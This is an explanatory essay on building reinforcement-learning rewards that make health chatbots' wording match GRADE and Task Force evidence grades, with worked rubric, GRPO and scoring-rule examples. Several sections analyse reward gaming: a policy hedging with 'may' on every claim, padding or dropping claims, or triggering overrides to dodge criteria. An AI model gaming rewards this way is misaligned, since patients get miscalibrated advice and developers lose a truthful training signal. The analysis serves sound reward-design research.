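# Can reward models for medical advice encode formal evidence-grading standards?

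## How guideline bodies grade evidence, and how health models are rewarded

In a clinical guideline, a panel of experts advises doctors and patients for or against a treatment, a test or a preventive measure. Panels usually work from a systematic review, in which researchers gather the relevant studies on a question and, where they can, pool the results into a single estimate. Because those studies vary widely in quality, many panels publish grades that show how far to trust the evidence and how firmly the panel stands behind the recommendation. The most common method is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. A working group began developing it in 2000, when health care had several competing grading systems. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it, including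 the World Health Organization and Cochrane, the international network that produces systematic reviews.

People also ask language models health questions. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score better more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the number that training tries to raise is the reward signal. A reward encodes an evidence grade if it is higher when an answer's wording matches the grade and lower when the answer sounds more or less certain than the grade warrants. Whether anyone can build such a reward depends first on what a grade means, and a GRADE rating means something more specific than its four-point scale suggests.

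### Rating the certainty of the evidence

GRADE guidance has spread over many articles in the past two decades. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) opened a seven-part *BMJ* series that reduces the method to the judgements reviewers need to compare treatments and advise individual patients. Certainty of evidence is how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or inside a chosen range, so raters pick the threshold before they rate anything. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two options. Raters can ask whether the treatment has any effect, which sets the threshold at zero, or whether the effect is big enough to matter, which sets it at the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would perceive as important. For the second question they measure the effect in absolute terms, since halving a risk could mean going from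 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%.

The choice of claim can change the grade. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the pooled trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the claim is that steroids reduce deaths at all, the interval excludes zero and raters don't lower the rating. If the claim is that steroids reduce deaths by at least 10 per 1,000, part of the interval is below that threshold and raters lower the rating one level. If the threshold is 5 per 1,000, the whole interval is above it and the rating isn't lowered. The trial data are the same in all three cases, so the grade depends on the claim as well as the trials.

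Raters also grade each outcome separately. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, illustrates this with nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The certainty is high for deep-vein clots without symptoms, where stockings cut the risk from about 10 per 1,000 low-risk travellers to 1. It is moderate for clots in veins near the surface, because the confidence interval includes a small increase in risk. For swollen legs, the estimate is large and very precise (4.7 points lower on a ten-point scale, give or take 0.2), but the certainty is low because the researchers measured swelling without blinding and on a scale that nobody had validated. A model that gave the evidence for flight stockings one overall grade could not be right about all three outcomes.

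The rating for a single outcome starts from the type of study. Randomised trials start at high, while observational studies start at low because people who took a treatment may differ from people who did not in ways that affect the result. Cochrane lets reviewers start observational studies at high if they use a particular checklist for bias, ROBINS-I, but then expects them to take off two levels for the missing randomisation, so the rating is usually still low.

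From the starting level, raters look for five reasons to rate down:

- Risk of bias means flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies, such as missing blinding or heavy loss of participants. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, suggest rating down when flawed studies dominate the pooled estimate, with possible cut-offs at 55% or 65% of the weight.
- Inconsistency means that the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
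- Indirectness means that the studies looked at somewhat different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question. Trials done mostly in people with diabetes are indirect evidence about heart patients in general.
- Imprecision means that the confidence interval is wide enough to cross the threshold. Implausibly large effects from small samples can also cost a level.
- Publication bias means that unfavourable studies never appeared. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those reached print. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished and 11 came out as if they had been positive.

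A serious problem lowers the evidence rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. The four levels are high, moderate, low and very low.

Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which a single problem lowers the certainty rating by two levels. Reviewers compared deaths on a reduced and a standard dose of corticosteroids in patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The evidence starts with a rating of high. The pooled estimate is 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 on the reduced dose, which exceeds the minimal important difference of 10 per 1,000, so the claim being rated is that the reduced dose brings an important reduction in deaths. But the confidence interval runs from 60 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 36 more. It crosses the threshold for an important benefit, which lowers the rating one level, and it extends well past 10 extra deaths per 1,000, an important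 harm, which lowers it another. The rating is therefore already low before the reviewers consider the other four reasons for downgrading.

Guyatt and colleagues add a second way to reach that verdict. They ask whether it would better inform a patient to say that the reduced dose *likely* lowers deaths by an important amount or that it *may*. If "may" seems right, they rate down twice. In Core GRADE, then, the wording helps determine the grade as well as following from it, which matters for anyone who wants to score wording.

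Ratings can also go up, mostly for observational studies. One reason is a large effect. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it two. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, and Guyatt and colleagues consider this effect large enough to raise the rating one level. A second reason is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect, but confounding can produce the same pattern. Several studies once found that pancreatic cancer rose with coffee consumption because heavier coffee drinkers also smoked more. The third reason is that every plausible remaining bias would have worked against the observed result. The GRADE Working Group and the Cochrane handbook list all three reasons, while the Core GRADE series keeps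 only large effects and dose-response. A benchmark or reward that checks a model's grading therefore has to specify which version of GRADE counts as correct.

Every step involves judgement, and the guideline studies discussed later address how often trained raters agree. But raters record the starting level, each deduction and the reason for it.

### The standard wording

Reviewers used to describe their findings however they liked, with phrases such as "limited evidence" or "no evidence to support", and readers found these hard to interpret. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, ran workshops and surveyed 110 people, most of them review or guideline methodologists, to agree on a template. Its core looks like this, with X for the treatment:

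| Certainty | When there is an effect | When there is little or none |
|---|---|---|
| High | X reduces the outcome | X results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | X probably (or likely) reduces the outcome | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may reduce the outcome, or the evidence suggests X reduces it | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X | The same sentence |

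In "hip protectors probably reduce the risk of hip fractures slightly", "slightly" gives the size of the effect and "probably" gives the certainty, so a scorer can check each separately. The Cochrane handbook has a real table that uses this wording, for probiotics given to children on antibiotics. In children under five, diarrhoea fell from 22.3% to 8.9% and the certainty was moderate, so the reviewers wrote that probiotics *probably* decrease it. In older children, it fell from 11.2% to 9% and the certainty was low, so they wrote *may*. A model should therefore use "probably" when advising the parent of a four-year-old and "may" when advising the parent of a seven-year-old, and anyone can look up the reason in the table.

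Fixed wording is attractive for a reward because a program, or a second language model, can compare the words in an answer with the words that belong to the grade. However, some of the words are less reliable than they look. Respondents to the survey complained that "may" could mean "may or may not". More than half rejected "suggests" in the example they saw, but Santesso and colleagues kept it as an option. They dropped "appears", which half of the respondents rejected and which sounded supernatural to some. A plain word search would also wrongly count the "may" in "you may take this with food", which expresses permission rather than uncertainty.

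For very low certainty evidence, respondents warned that readers could misinterpret "we are uncertain" and preferred "the evidence is uncertain", which the 2020 template adopted. The 2025 *BMJ* series nonetheless uses "We are very uncertain" for that level. The difference is small in a Cochrane review, but when a chatbot says "I am very uncertain whether this works", the reader cannot tell whether it is describing the trials or its own understanding of them.

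### From certainty to a recommendation

After grading the evidence, panels decide separately what to recommend. A recommendation is either for or against, and either strong or conditional (some bodies say "weak"). Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel should make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. For an individual patient, panels mainly weigh the benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when the panel is deciding for a whole population.

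Certainty is thus one of several factors that determine the strength of a recommendation. Panels that follow Core GRADE generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, but even then a conditional recommendation may be right. For example, trials can show with high certainty both that a cancer drug prolongs life and that it is very toxic. Informed patients would then make different choices, so the recommendation should be conditional. Strong recommendations based on weak evidence are rarer. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline-writing software, describes a life-threatening illness for which a treatment might save lives and has tolerable side effects. A panel can strongly recommend the treatment despite the weak evidence, because it would have little to regret if later trials proved the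 recommendation wrong.

Recommendations have standard wording too. A transplant guideline from 2026, *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for conditional ones. A strong recommendation means that all or almost all informed people would follow the advice. A conditional one means that most would but a substantial number would not, so doctors should take time to find out which group their patient belongs to. The verb "suggest" can therefore report low certainty, as in "the evidence suggests X reduces pain", or a conditional recommendation, as in "we suggest X", which may rest on evidence of any certainty. A scorer that treated "suggests" as a single signal would confuse the certainty of evidence with the strength of a recommendation.

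### The Task Force letters

Not every guideline body keeps the two scales apart. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American primary care on screening and other preventive services for people without symptoms, issues a single letter. Its members first judge how certain they are about the net benefit of a service, meaning benefits minus harms, and how large that net benefit is. Then they look up the letter in a grid:

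| Certainty of net benefit | Substantial | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

Grades A and B mean that doctors should offer the service. C means they should offer it selectively, depending on the patient's circumstances and preferences. D means they should discourage it. I, for insufficient, is formally a statement rather than a recommendation. It means that the evidence is missing, poor or conflicting, and the Task Force cannot determine the balance of benefits and harms.

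A D means the Task Force has at least moderate certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. An I means the Task Force does not know whether the service has a net benefit, so it should not be read as a low mark on a school grading scale. A model that tells a patient "experts advise against this test" when the letter is an I has invented a finding. The opposite error is to say "the evidence isn't clear yet" about a service with a D, which hides the Task Force's conclusion from the patient. Both statements sound cautious, so a scorer that counted cautious phrases would pass them.

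The letters also lose information. Three cells of the grid give a B, so a B alone doesn't show whether the certainty was high or moderate. The same service can also get different letters for different people. Screening for colorectal cancer, for example, has a B for adults aged 45 to 49, an A from 50 to 75, and a C after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*.

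The Task Force's letters also don't translate directly into GRADE. The Task Force always gives an I when certainty is low, whereas a GRADE panel with low-certainty evidence can still write "we suggest". The Task Force does not consider the cost of a service, but a GRADE panel may. The Task Force rates certainty about a service's net benefit, while GRADE raters assess certainty for one outcome at a time. Two bodies could therefore read the same trials, follow their own rules correctly and publish different advice. For a guideline-anchored reward, one whose criteria refer to identified, dated recommendations and their grades, the body it follows has to be specified.

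### How a score becomes training

Developers have two common ways to score an answer that no program can simply mark right or wrong. The older one is a reward model trained on preferences. People read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a model $r$ that assigns a score to any answer, such that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will pick:

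$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. With a one-point gap, the higher-scoring answer's chance is about 73%. Fitting adjusts $r$ to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The reward model can then score millions of new answers without further human comparisons. The formula doesn't refer to trials or grades, so the scores reflect whatever people based their choices on, whether they checked the wording against the evidence or liked fluent, assured prose. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that preference-trained models tend to rely on superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

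The newer way is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular question. A second language model, the verifier, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. With $k$ criteria, where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer $\hat{y}$ to prompt $x$ meets it and 0 if not, the reward is

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

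That is the share of the available weight that the answer earned, and it lies between 0 and 1 when the weights are positive. A mathematics problem with a known solution is the special case with one criterion, which is whether the answer matches the solution. Gunjal and colleagues label criteria as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). They word pitfall criteria so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the pitfall.

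Take a parent who asks whether a probiotic will prevent diarrhoea in a three-year-old on antibiotics. An invented rubric could have four items:

- essential: the answer states that probiotics *probably* reduce the risk
- important: it gives the numbers, about 22 children in 100 without and 9 with
- optional: it mentions the dose
- pitfall: it avoids presenting as settled that probiotics also shorten diarrhoea, for which the certainty is low

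The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that meets everything except the dose earns 2.6, for a reward of 0.90. An answer that states flatly that probiotics prevent diarrhoea, but gets the other three items right, earns 1.9, for a reward of 0.66. The flat claim lowers the reward by about a third, and the weights alone determine the size of that reduction.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the verifier the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. That version did better in their tests, though separate weights make it easier to see where a score came from. In both versions, they wanted each criterion to be self-contained, so that a verifier could judge it without outside knowledge. An evidence grade would therefore have to be stated in the criterion. A criterion such as "describes the certainty correctly" doesn't specify the certainty, so their verifier, the small model GPT-4o-mini,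 would have to guess it. For their set of 20,000 medical prompts, GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 items each. A grade could enter the reward this way if the reference answer contained it or if GPT-4o supplied it from memory.

The last step turns scores into changes in the policy. Gunjal and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and the verifier scores them all. GRPO then compares each answer with its own group:

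$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ in a group of $n$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make each word of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The method limits the size of each adjustment and usually also penalises the policy for drifting too far from its starting model. Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate the policy's expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

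Suppose the policy writes four answers about the probiotic. One scores 0.90. Two make the flat claim and score 0.66. The fourth correctly says "probably" but meets no other criterion and scores 0.34. The mean is 0.64, and the advantages are roughly +1.3, +0.1, +0.1 and −1.5. Training pushes the policy strongly towards the best answer and slightly towards the two overconfident ones, because they beat the average. It pushes the policy away from the fourth answer, even though that answer expressed the right certainty. Over thousands of prompts the certainty criterion should still have an effect, since answers that meet it score higher than otherwise identical answers that do not, but its signal is mixed with those from every other criterion in the rubric.

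If all the answers in a group meet a criterion, or none of them does, the criterion adds the same amount to every score, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the mean. The criterion therefore cannot make a policy more likely to write "may" about a low-certainty treatment, however heavily it is weighted, unless some of the policy's answers already use the word.

### One sentence of advice, three quantities

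Suppose a model now tells the parent: "A probiotic will probably prevent diarrhoea while your three-year-old takes this antibiotic, and I'd suggest giving one."

"Probably" is the GRADE word for moderate-certainty evidence, whoever writes the sentence. The Cochrane reviewers rated the evidence moderate because many participants had dropped out of the trials.

"I'd suggest" expresses the strength of a recommendation, here a conditional one invented for the example. That strength depends on more than the trials. If probiotics became very expensive, or if most parents turned out not to mind a few days of diarrhoea, a panel might withdraw the suggestion without changing "probably".

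Model confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, and the sentence doesn't express it. The model might have the Cochrane table in its context and assign a very high probability to the rating being moderate. It might instead have only partial recall of something about probiotics and have produced "probably" because advice often sounds like that. The parent reads the same words in both cases. Many parents would take "probably" as the model's own doubt, so stated certainty, the certainty that an answer's wording conveys to its reader, needs to be measured separately from the grade. Counting hedges, the words and phrases that express doubt, does not measure it, because the count includes both "probably", which the evidence warrants here, and "I'm not a doctor, but", which carries no information about the trials.

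The model's confidence and the certainty of the evidence differ most clearly for the seven-year-old, where the grade is low. A well-informed model can be very confident that the evidence is of low certainty, and should then write "may". Some researchers, as Gunjal and colleagues mention, have used a model's internal confidence as the reward. That could give the maximum score to the unqualified claim that probiotics prevent diarrhoea in seven-year-olds, if the model was confident in it.

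## Theory: four ways to put an evidence grade into a reward

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) propose a guideline-anchored reward as part of a critique of HealthBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores health answers against criteria that physicians wrote. They object that these criteria rest on expert opinion instead of high-tier clinical evidence. A physician may turn a regional habit or a personal preference into a criterion, and a model trained to satisfy it would learn that habit or preference. Biases in the automated scoring can make this worse. Mutisya and colleagues expect the most harm in low- and middle-income countries, because the benchmark has little coverage of neglected tropical diseases and may conflict with regional guidelines.

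The objection is about where the criteria come from, and doesn't show that any particular criterion is wrong. Physicians read guidelines too, so their criteria may already reflect them. Switching to guidelines wouldn't remove expert judgement either, since a GRADE panel uses it at every step of a rating and again when it weighs benefits against harms. But a panel publishes its grade and its reasons, so anyone who disputes a criterion can check both.

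Mutisya and colleagues propose anchoring rewards in version-controlled clinical guidelines that include systematic reviews and GRADE ratings. Their plan has four technical parts: rubric-to-guideline linkage, evidence-weighted scoring, contextual override logic and delayed outcome feedback. They call it a roadmap, and their abstract reports no trained model. Read literally, each part's name suggests a mechanism, and other groups have since built similar versions of some of these mechanisms.

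### From guideline to criterion

Rubric-to-guideline linkage would tie each rubric criterion to the recommendation behind it, along with that recommendation's date, outcome and grade. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for clinical AI, does something close to this. To write a rubric, an agent looks for guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then randomised trials and finally observational studies, and it tracks the certainty of what it finds. The paper calls this order the GRADE hierarchy, but GRADE doesn't rank guidelines above reviews. A guideline can rest on evidence of very low certainty, so the link has to include the grade as well as the recommendation.

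The link also needs a date. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) has 65 questions based on 50 Cochrane reviews that appeared between July and October 2026. For 29 of the questions, an earlier version of the review had a comparable conclusion about the main outcome, and in 11 of those 29 the conclusion had since changed. A reward built on the earlier versions would have trained a model to give outdated answers to those 11 questions.

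Contextual override logic would suspend a criterion where it doesn't fit the patient or the place. If a guideline recommends a drug that nobody sells in the patient's country, the criterion "recommends the drug" should count toward neither the points earned nor the points available. The trigger would have to come from the patient's question or a fixed list, because if the policy's own answer could trigger the override, the policy could learn to write "this drug may not be available to you" whenever a criterion was hard to meet.

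Delayed outcome feedback would adjust the reward once the patient's outcome is known. *CLR-voyance* (2026) describes a similar method for training hospital decision support. A language model with access to the later part of a patient's record writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric, with criteria weighted from −10 to +10. The policy has to answer from the earlier part alone. Some criteria reflect what the care team did next, so expert opinion still influences the reward.

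Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a single piece of advice was good. By the Cochrane figures for children under five, advice to skip a probiotic would look right in about 78 families out of 100, and advice to give one would look wrong in about 9. The difference would emerge over thousands of children, but by then the developer would be running an observational study of the treatment, and families who follow advice usually differ from those who don't. Even with that many outcomes, the policy could not learn from them how certain the published evidence was when it gave the advice.

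A developer could put an evidence grade into a reward in four ways. Evidence-weighted scoring, the method Mutisya and colleagues name, uses the grade to set how much a criterion counts. A developer could also make the grade a target that an answer's wording must match, reward the steps a reviewer takes to reach a grade, or use the grade as a gate that blocks the rest of the reward. These designs train different behaviour, and weighting has the least effect on how certain an answer sounds.

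### The grade as a weight

A rubric might have two criteria worth 5 points each, one for a claim that rests on high-certainty evidence (weight 1) and one for a claim that rests on very low certainty evidence (weight 0.25). An answer that states both claims without qualification earns 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 6.25 points. An answer that also says the evidence for the second claim is very uncertain earns the same score. GRPO gives the two answers the same advantage, so training does not favor the accurate one.

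An answer that omits the second claim scores 5. The weight therefore affects which claims a policy makes, and if answer length is limited, the policy would learn to omit the weakly supported one. A patient who asked about that treatment would get a less complete answer, when it would be more useful to say that nobody knows yet.

Even this effect disappears when all the criteria for a question have the same grade. The standard rubric formula divides the points earned by the points available, so a common factor of 0.25 cancels. Without that division, GRPO would still remove the factor when it divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training would therefore reinforce unhedged claims about an almost untested remedy as strongly as those about a well-proven drug.

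Weights do help where the criteria compete. If an answer has room for only one treatment, weights of 5 and 1.25 points will steer the policy to the better-supported one. A developer could also change the second criterion to "states that the evidence is very uncertain", and then the flat answer would lose points. But that design would encode the evidence grade in the criterion's wording rather than in its weight.

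### The grade as a target for the wording

To reward a match, number the grades from 1 for very low to 4 for high. Let $g$ be the published grade of a claim and $s$ the stated certainty, which a verifier reads from the answer. A simple loss is

$$L = \frac{(g - s)^2}{9}$$

and the reward is $1 - L$. Dividing by 9 sets the largest possible error, three levels, to a loss of 1. An error of one level costs 0.11 and an error of two levels costs 0.44. In the example with two claims, the flat answer has losses of 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5, while the answer that admits the uncertainty has no loss at all.

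The average should cover a fixed list of claims from the rubric. Otherwise a policy could raise its average by padding the answer with claims it can grade correctly, or by dropping those it can't.

Gumus built a benchmark on much the same principle. An agent searches the medical literature and answers a question about a treatment, and a language model scores the answer against a rubric. The agent earns 2 points if the GRADE level it gives is within one level of the Cochrane review's, and 1 more if its wording fits the exact level, on a scale close to GRADE's standard wording. It earns another point for giving a reason that the review gave for rating the evidence down. It loses 3 points if it overclaims, either by stating a certainty more than one level too high or by presenting the effect as proven. The remaining points are for items such as the direction and size of the effect, harms and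 citations. The final score is the net total divided by the 10 to 12 points available, with a minimum of zero.

Gumus used this rubric to evaluate agents, not to train them. Four open-weight models had average scores between 0.839 and 0.895 when they could find the Cochrane review. Their most frequent failure was wording that didn't match the strength of the evidence, which occurred in 19% to 33% of answers depending on the model. In 78% of those failures, the wording was too strong. The agents could get most things right about a treatment, often after finding the review, and still overstate how certain the evidence was.

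Training on this score would not penalize overclaiming in an answer that a fabricated citation (−6 points) had already reduced to zero, because scores can't go below zero. The verifier also needs checking before it scores real answers. When Gumus submitted empty answers as a test, the scoring model classified them as refusals on 14 of 30 questions, and Gumus had to reword the refusal penalty.

### How well a constant hedge scores

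The matching loss has a weakness of its own. Suppose that 10% of the claims in a training set have high certainty, 25% moderate, 40% low and 25% very low. A policy that says "may" about everything states low certainty every time. It is two levels out on the high claims, one level out on the moderate and very low ones, and right about the rest, so its average loss is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1}{9} = 0.10$$

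It earns an average reward of 0.90 without using evidence from any trial. The table shows what each constant answer loses on this invented mix and on the 64 questions from Gumus that have a GRADE level (12 high, 23 moderate, 20 low and 9 very low).

| The policy always states | Loss, invented mix | Loss, Gumus's questions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.14 |
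| Very low | 0.26 | 0.38 |

So a reward of 0.90 could mean that a model reads evidence well or that it always uses the same word. A better measure is the share of the best constant's loss that the model eliminates, $1 - L/L_0$, where $L$ is the model's loss and $L_0$ is the lowest loss in the column. On the invented mix, a model with a loss of 0.08 has a reward of 0.92 but has eliminated only a fifth of the best constant's loss. A model that picks the exact grade for 60% of the claims and is two levels off on the other 40% has a loss of 0.18, which is worse than the constant "may", even though "may" is exactly right for only 40% of the claims.

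Gumus's certainty points can be gamed in the same way. An agent that always reported low certainty and wrote "may" would be within one level on 52 of the 64 questions and exactly right on 20. It would never trigger the overclaiming penalty, because "low" is only one level above the lowest grade, "very low". It would earn 124 of the 192 points available for level and wording, or 65%. An agent that always answered "moderate" would be within one level on 55 questions but would earn 55% of the points after penalties.

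A policy that can't tell the grades apart will tend to settle on the constant hedge, even though a perfect match has no loss. Subtracting the baseline from the reward doesn't change this under GRPO, which already subtracts each group's average. Changing the mix of claims helps more. With equal numbers at each grade, the loss from always saying "low" rises from 0.10 to 0.17. The policy also needs a way to learn the grade, from its training or by looking it up, because no scoring formula can supply missing information.

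### Forecasting a grade

A policy may have information about the trials but not about which threshold the panel chose, and so reasonably assign a probability of one half each to high and low. Under the squared loss, stating either of those grades gives an expected loss of 0.22. Stating "moderate" gives the lowest expected loss, 0.11, even though the policy assigns that grade zero probability.

A developer can avoid this by asking for probabilities and scoring them with a proper scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, $(a - q)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability of an event and $a$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. For an event with true probability $p$, the expected score is

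$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The slope of the expected score with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$, so the expected score is lowest at $q = p$. The plain distance $|a - q|$ is not proper, because if $p$ is 0.6, a forecaster minimises the expected distance by claiming $q = 1$.

GRADE levels have an order, and forecasting "high" for a very low grade should cost more than forecasting "low". The ranked probability score takes account of this. Let $F_k$ be the total probability that a forecast gives to level $k$ or anything below it, and let $O_k$ be 1 if the published grade is at level $k$ or below and 0 if it is higher. Then

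$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}(F_k - O_k)^2$$

Each term is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the grade is low or worse. Brier scores are proper, so the whole score is too. A forecast of 20% very low, 50% low and 30% moderate scores 0.04 if the published grade is low, 0.18 if it is moderate and 0.51 if it is high. A forecast of 100% low would score 0, 0.33 and 0.67. If the policy gives high and low a 50% chance each, reporting that split scores 0.17 whichever is right, while reporting 100% moderate scores 0.33.

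A proper rule still needs a baseline, because a policy could ignore the question and always forecast the overall frequencies, which in the invented mix are 10% high, 25% moderate, 40% low and 25% very low. Its expected score would be 0.17, against 0.23 for always forecasting 100% low. Forecasting the overall frequencies is perfectly calibrated, because each grade turns up as often as predicted, but it gives a patient no information about any particular treatment.

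Patients read advice in sentences, so the probabilities would have to go in a separate field that the developer scores and the patient never sees. A second criterion would then check that the wording of the advice matches the probabilities.

### Rewarding the steps of appraisal

An answer can state the right grade for the wrong reasons. In the vasculitis example, the reviewers rated the evidence down two levels because the confidence interval was very wide. A policy that answered "low certainty, because the trials were unblinded and disagreed with one another" would incur no matching loss, even though both reasons are wrong. If a large new trial narrowed the interval, those reasons would give no basis for raising the rating.

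Different deductions can lead to the same grade. If each of the five reasons for rating down can lower the grade by zero, one or two levels, there are 15 ways for randomised trials to go from high to low. Five involve one very serious problem and ten involve two serious ones. A reward for appraisal would compare the policy's starting level and each of its deductions with those in the published evidence table. It would give partial credit to a policy that spotted the wide interval but took off only one level. Gumus does this in a limited way by awarding a point for giving one of the review's reasons.

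*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models with rewards for asking a question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. Its appraisal criteria cover fidelity to the retrieved passages, conflicts between them and whether they are sufficient, but not their GRADE level. A policy could meet all of these criteria while faithfully summarising one small, badly run trial.

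A more detailed reward also gives the verifier more chances to err. If it agreed with the reviewers 90% of the time on each of the five reasons, and its errors were independent, it would agree on all five only 59% of the time. Many of these errors would cancel in the final grade, but a reward for every step would train the policy on all of them. Longer appraisals also make answers longer, and a parent asking about a probiotic may not need a paragraph on publication bias. A developer could avoid this by scoring the appraisal in the model's reasoning and leaving it out of the reply.

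### The grade as a gate or an override

Every additive score lets good points make up for bad ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory and instead uses a "thresholded, conjunctive" model, in which an answer has to meet enough criteria together. Under the probiotic rubric from the previous section, the answer that flatly promised prevention still scored 0.66 because it got everything else right, whereas a gate would have reduced its score to zero.

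Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a model with a gate of this kind, though theirs tests whether sources support the claims and does not test a grade. The agent searches guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts, then writes a list of claims with citations and a final answer. A second model estimates the probability that each claim follows from the passages cited for it. The reward is

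$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + \lambda_2 r_{\text{valid}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_4 r_{\text{concise}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The term $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average support for the claims, but it becomes a penalty if any claim fails to clear a fixed threshold. The bracketed factor then drops to 0, and the agent gets no credit for a correct answer. The other two terms reward relevant searches and penalise excessive ones.

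Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that correctly recommends a heart drug but cites a 38% reduction in events from memory, when the trial found 14%. The gate is meant to prevent such errors. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose by about 5 points over the supervised starting model, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. With the full reward, that share fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%, slightly higher than without the gate.

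The same gate wouldn't enforce GRADE, because a claim from a poorly run trial passes as long as the passage supports it. A gate for certainty would replace the bracket with a test that the stated certainty is no higher than the published grade. A policy could always pass that test by labeling all evidence very uncertain, so the gate would also need a matching reward to penalize excessive caution.

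Gates also make it harder for a policy to start learning. If all 16 answers in a group overclaim, they all get zero for the gated part, so that part gives GRPO no signal to learn from. An answer one level too strong gets the same zero as one three levels too strong, whereas the matching loss separates them by 0.89. Chen and colleagues dealt with the early stage by first training on examples from a stronger model, keeping only those with correct answers and well-supported claims.

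An override replaces the total reward instead of blocking part of it. *GLoC-EHR* (2026), which trains a model to reason over hospital records, gives −1.5 to any answer that is missing, is invalid or gives away the patient's future outcome, whatever its other scores. That is below −1.35, the lowest total for a valid answer. If the override were −1, a model whose valid answer would score below −1 could do better by not answering. In a guideline-anchored reward, an override might suit errors that invert a recommendation, such as telling a patient that the Task Force advises against a test when it has issued an I statement. It seems too blunt for a difference of one GRADE level, on which two careful panels might disagree.

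### Rewards for the model's own confidence

Several groups have built rewards for model confidence. These can resemble rewards for evidence grades because both produce cautious language, but confidence rewards train a policy to predict whether its own answer is correct.

Damani and colleagues ask the policy for an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score:

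$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the policy reports it honestly, the expected reward works out at $p^2$. That rises with $p$, so the policy gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and by being candid about the odds.

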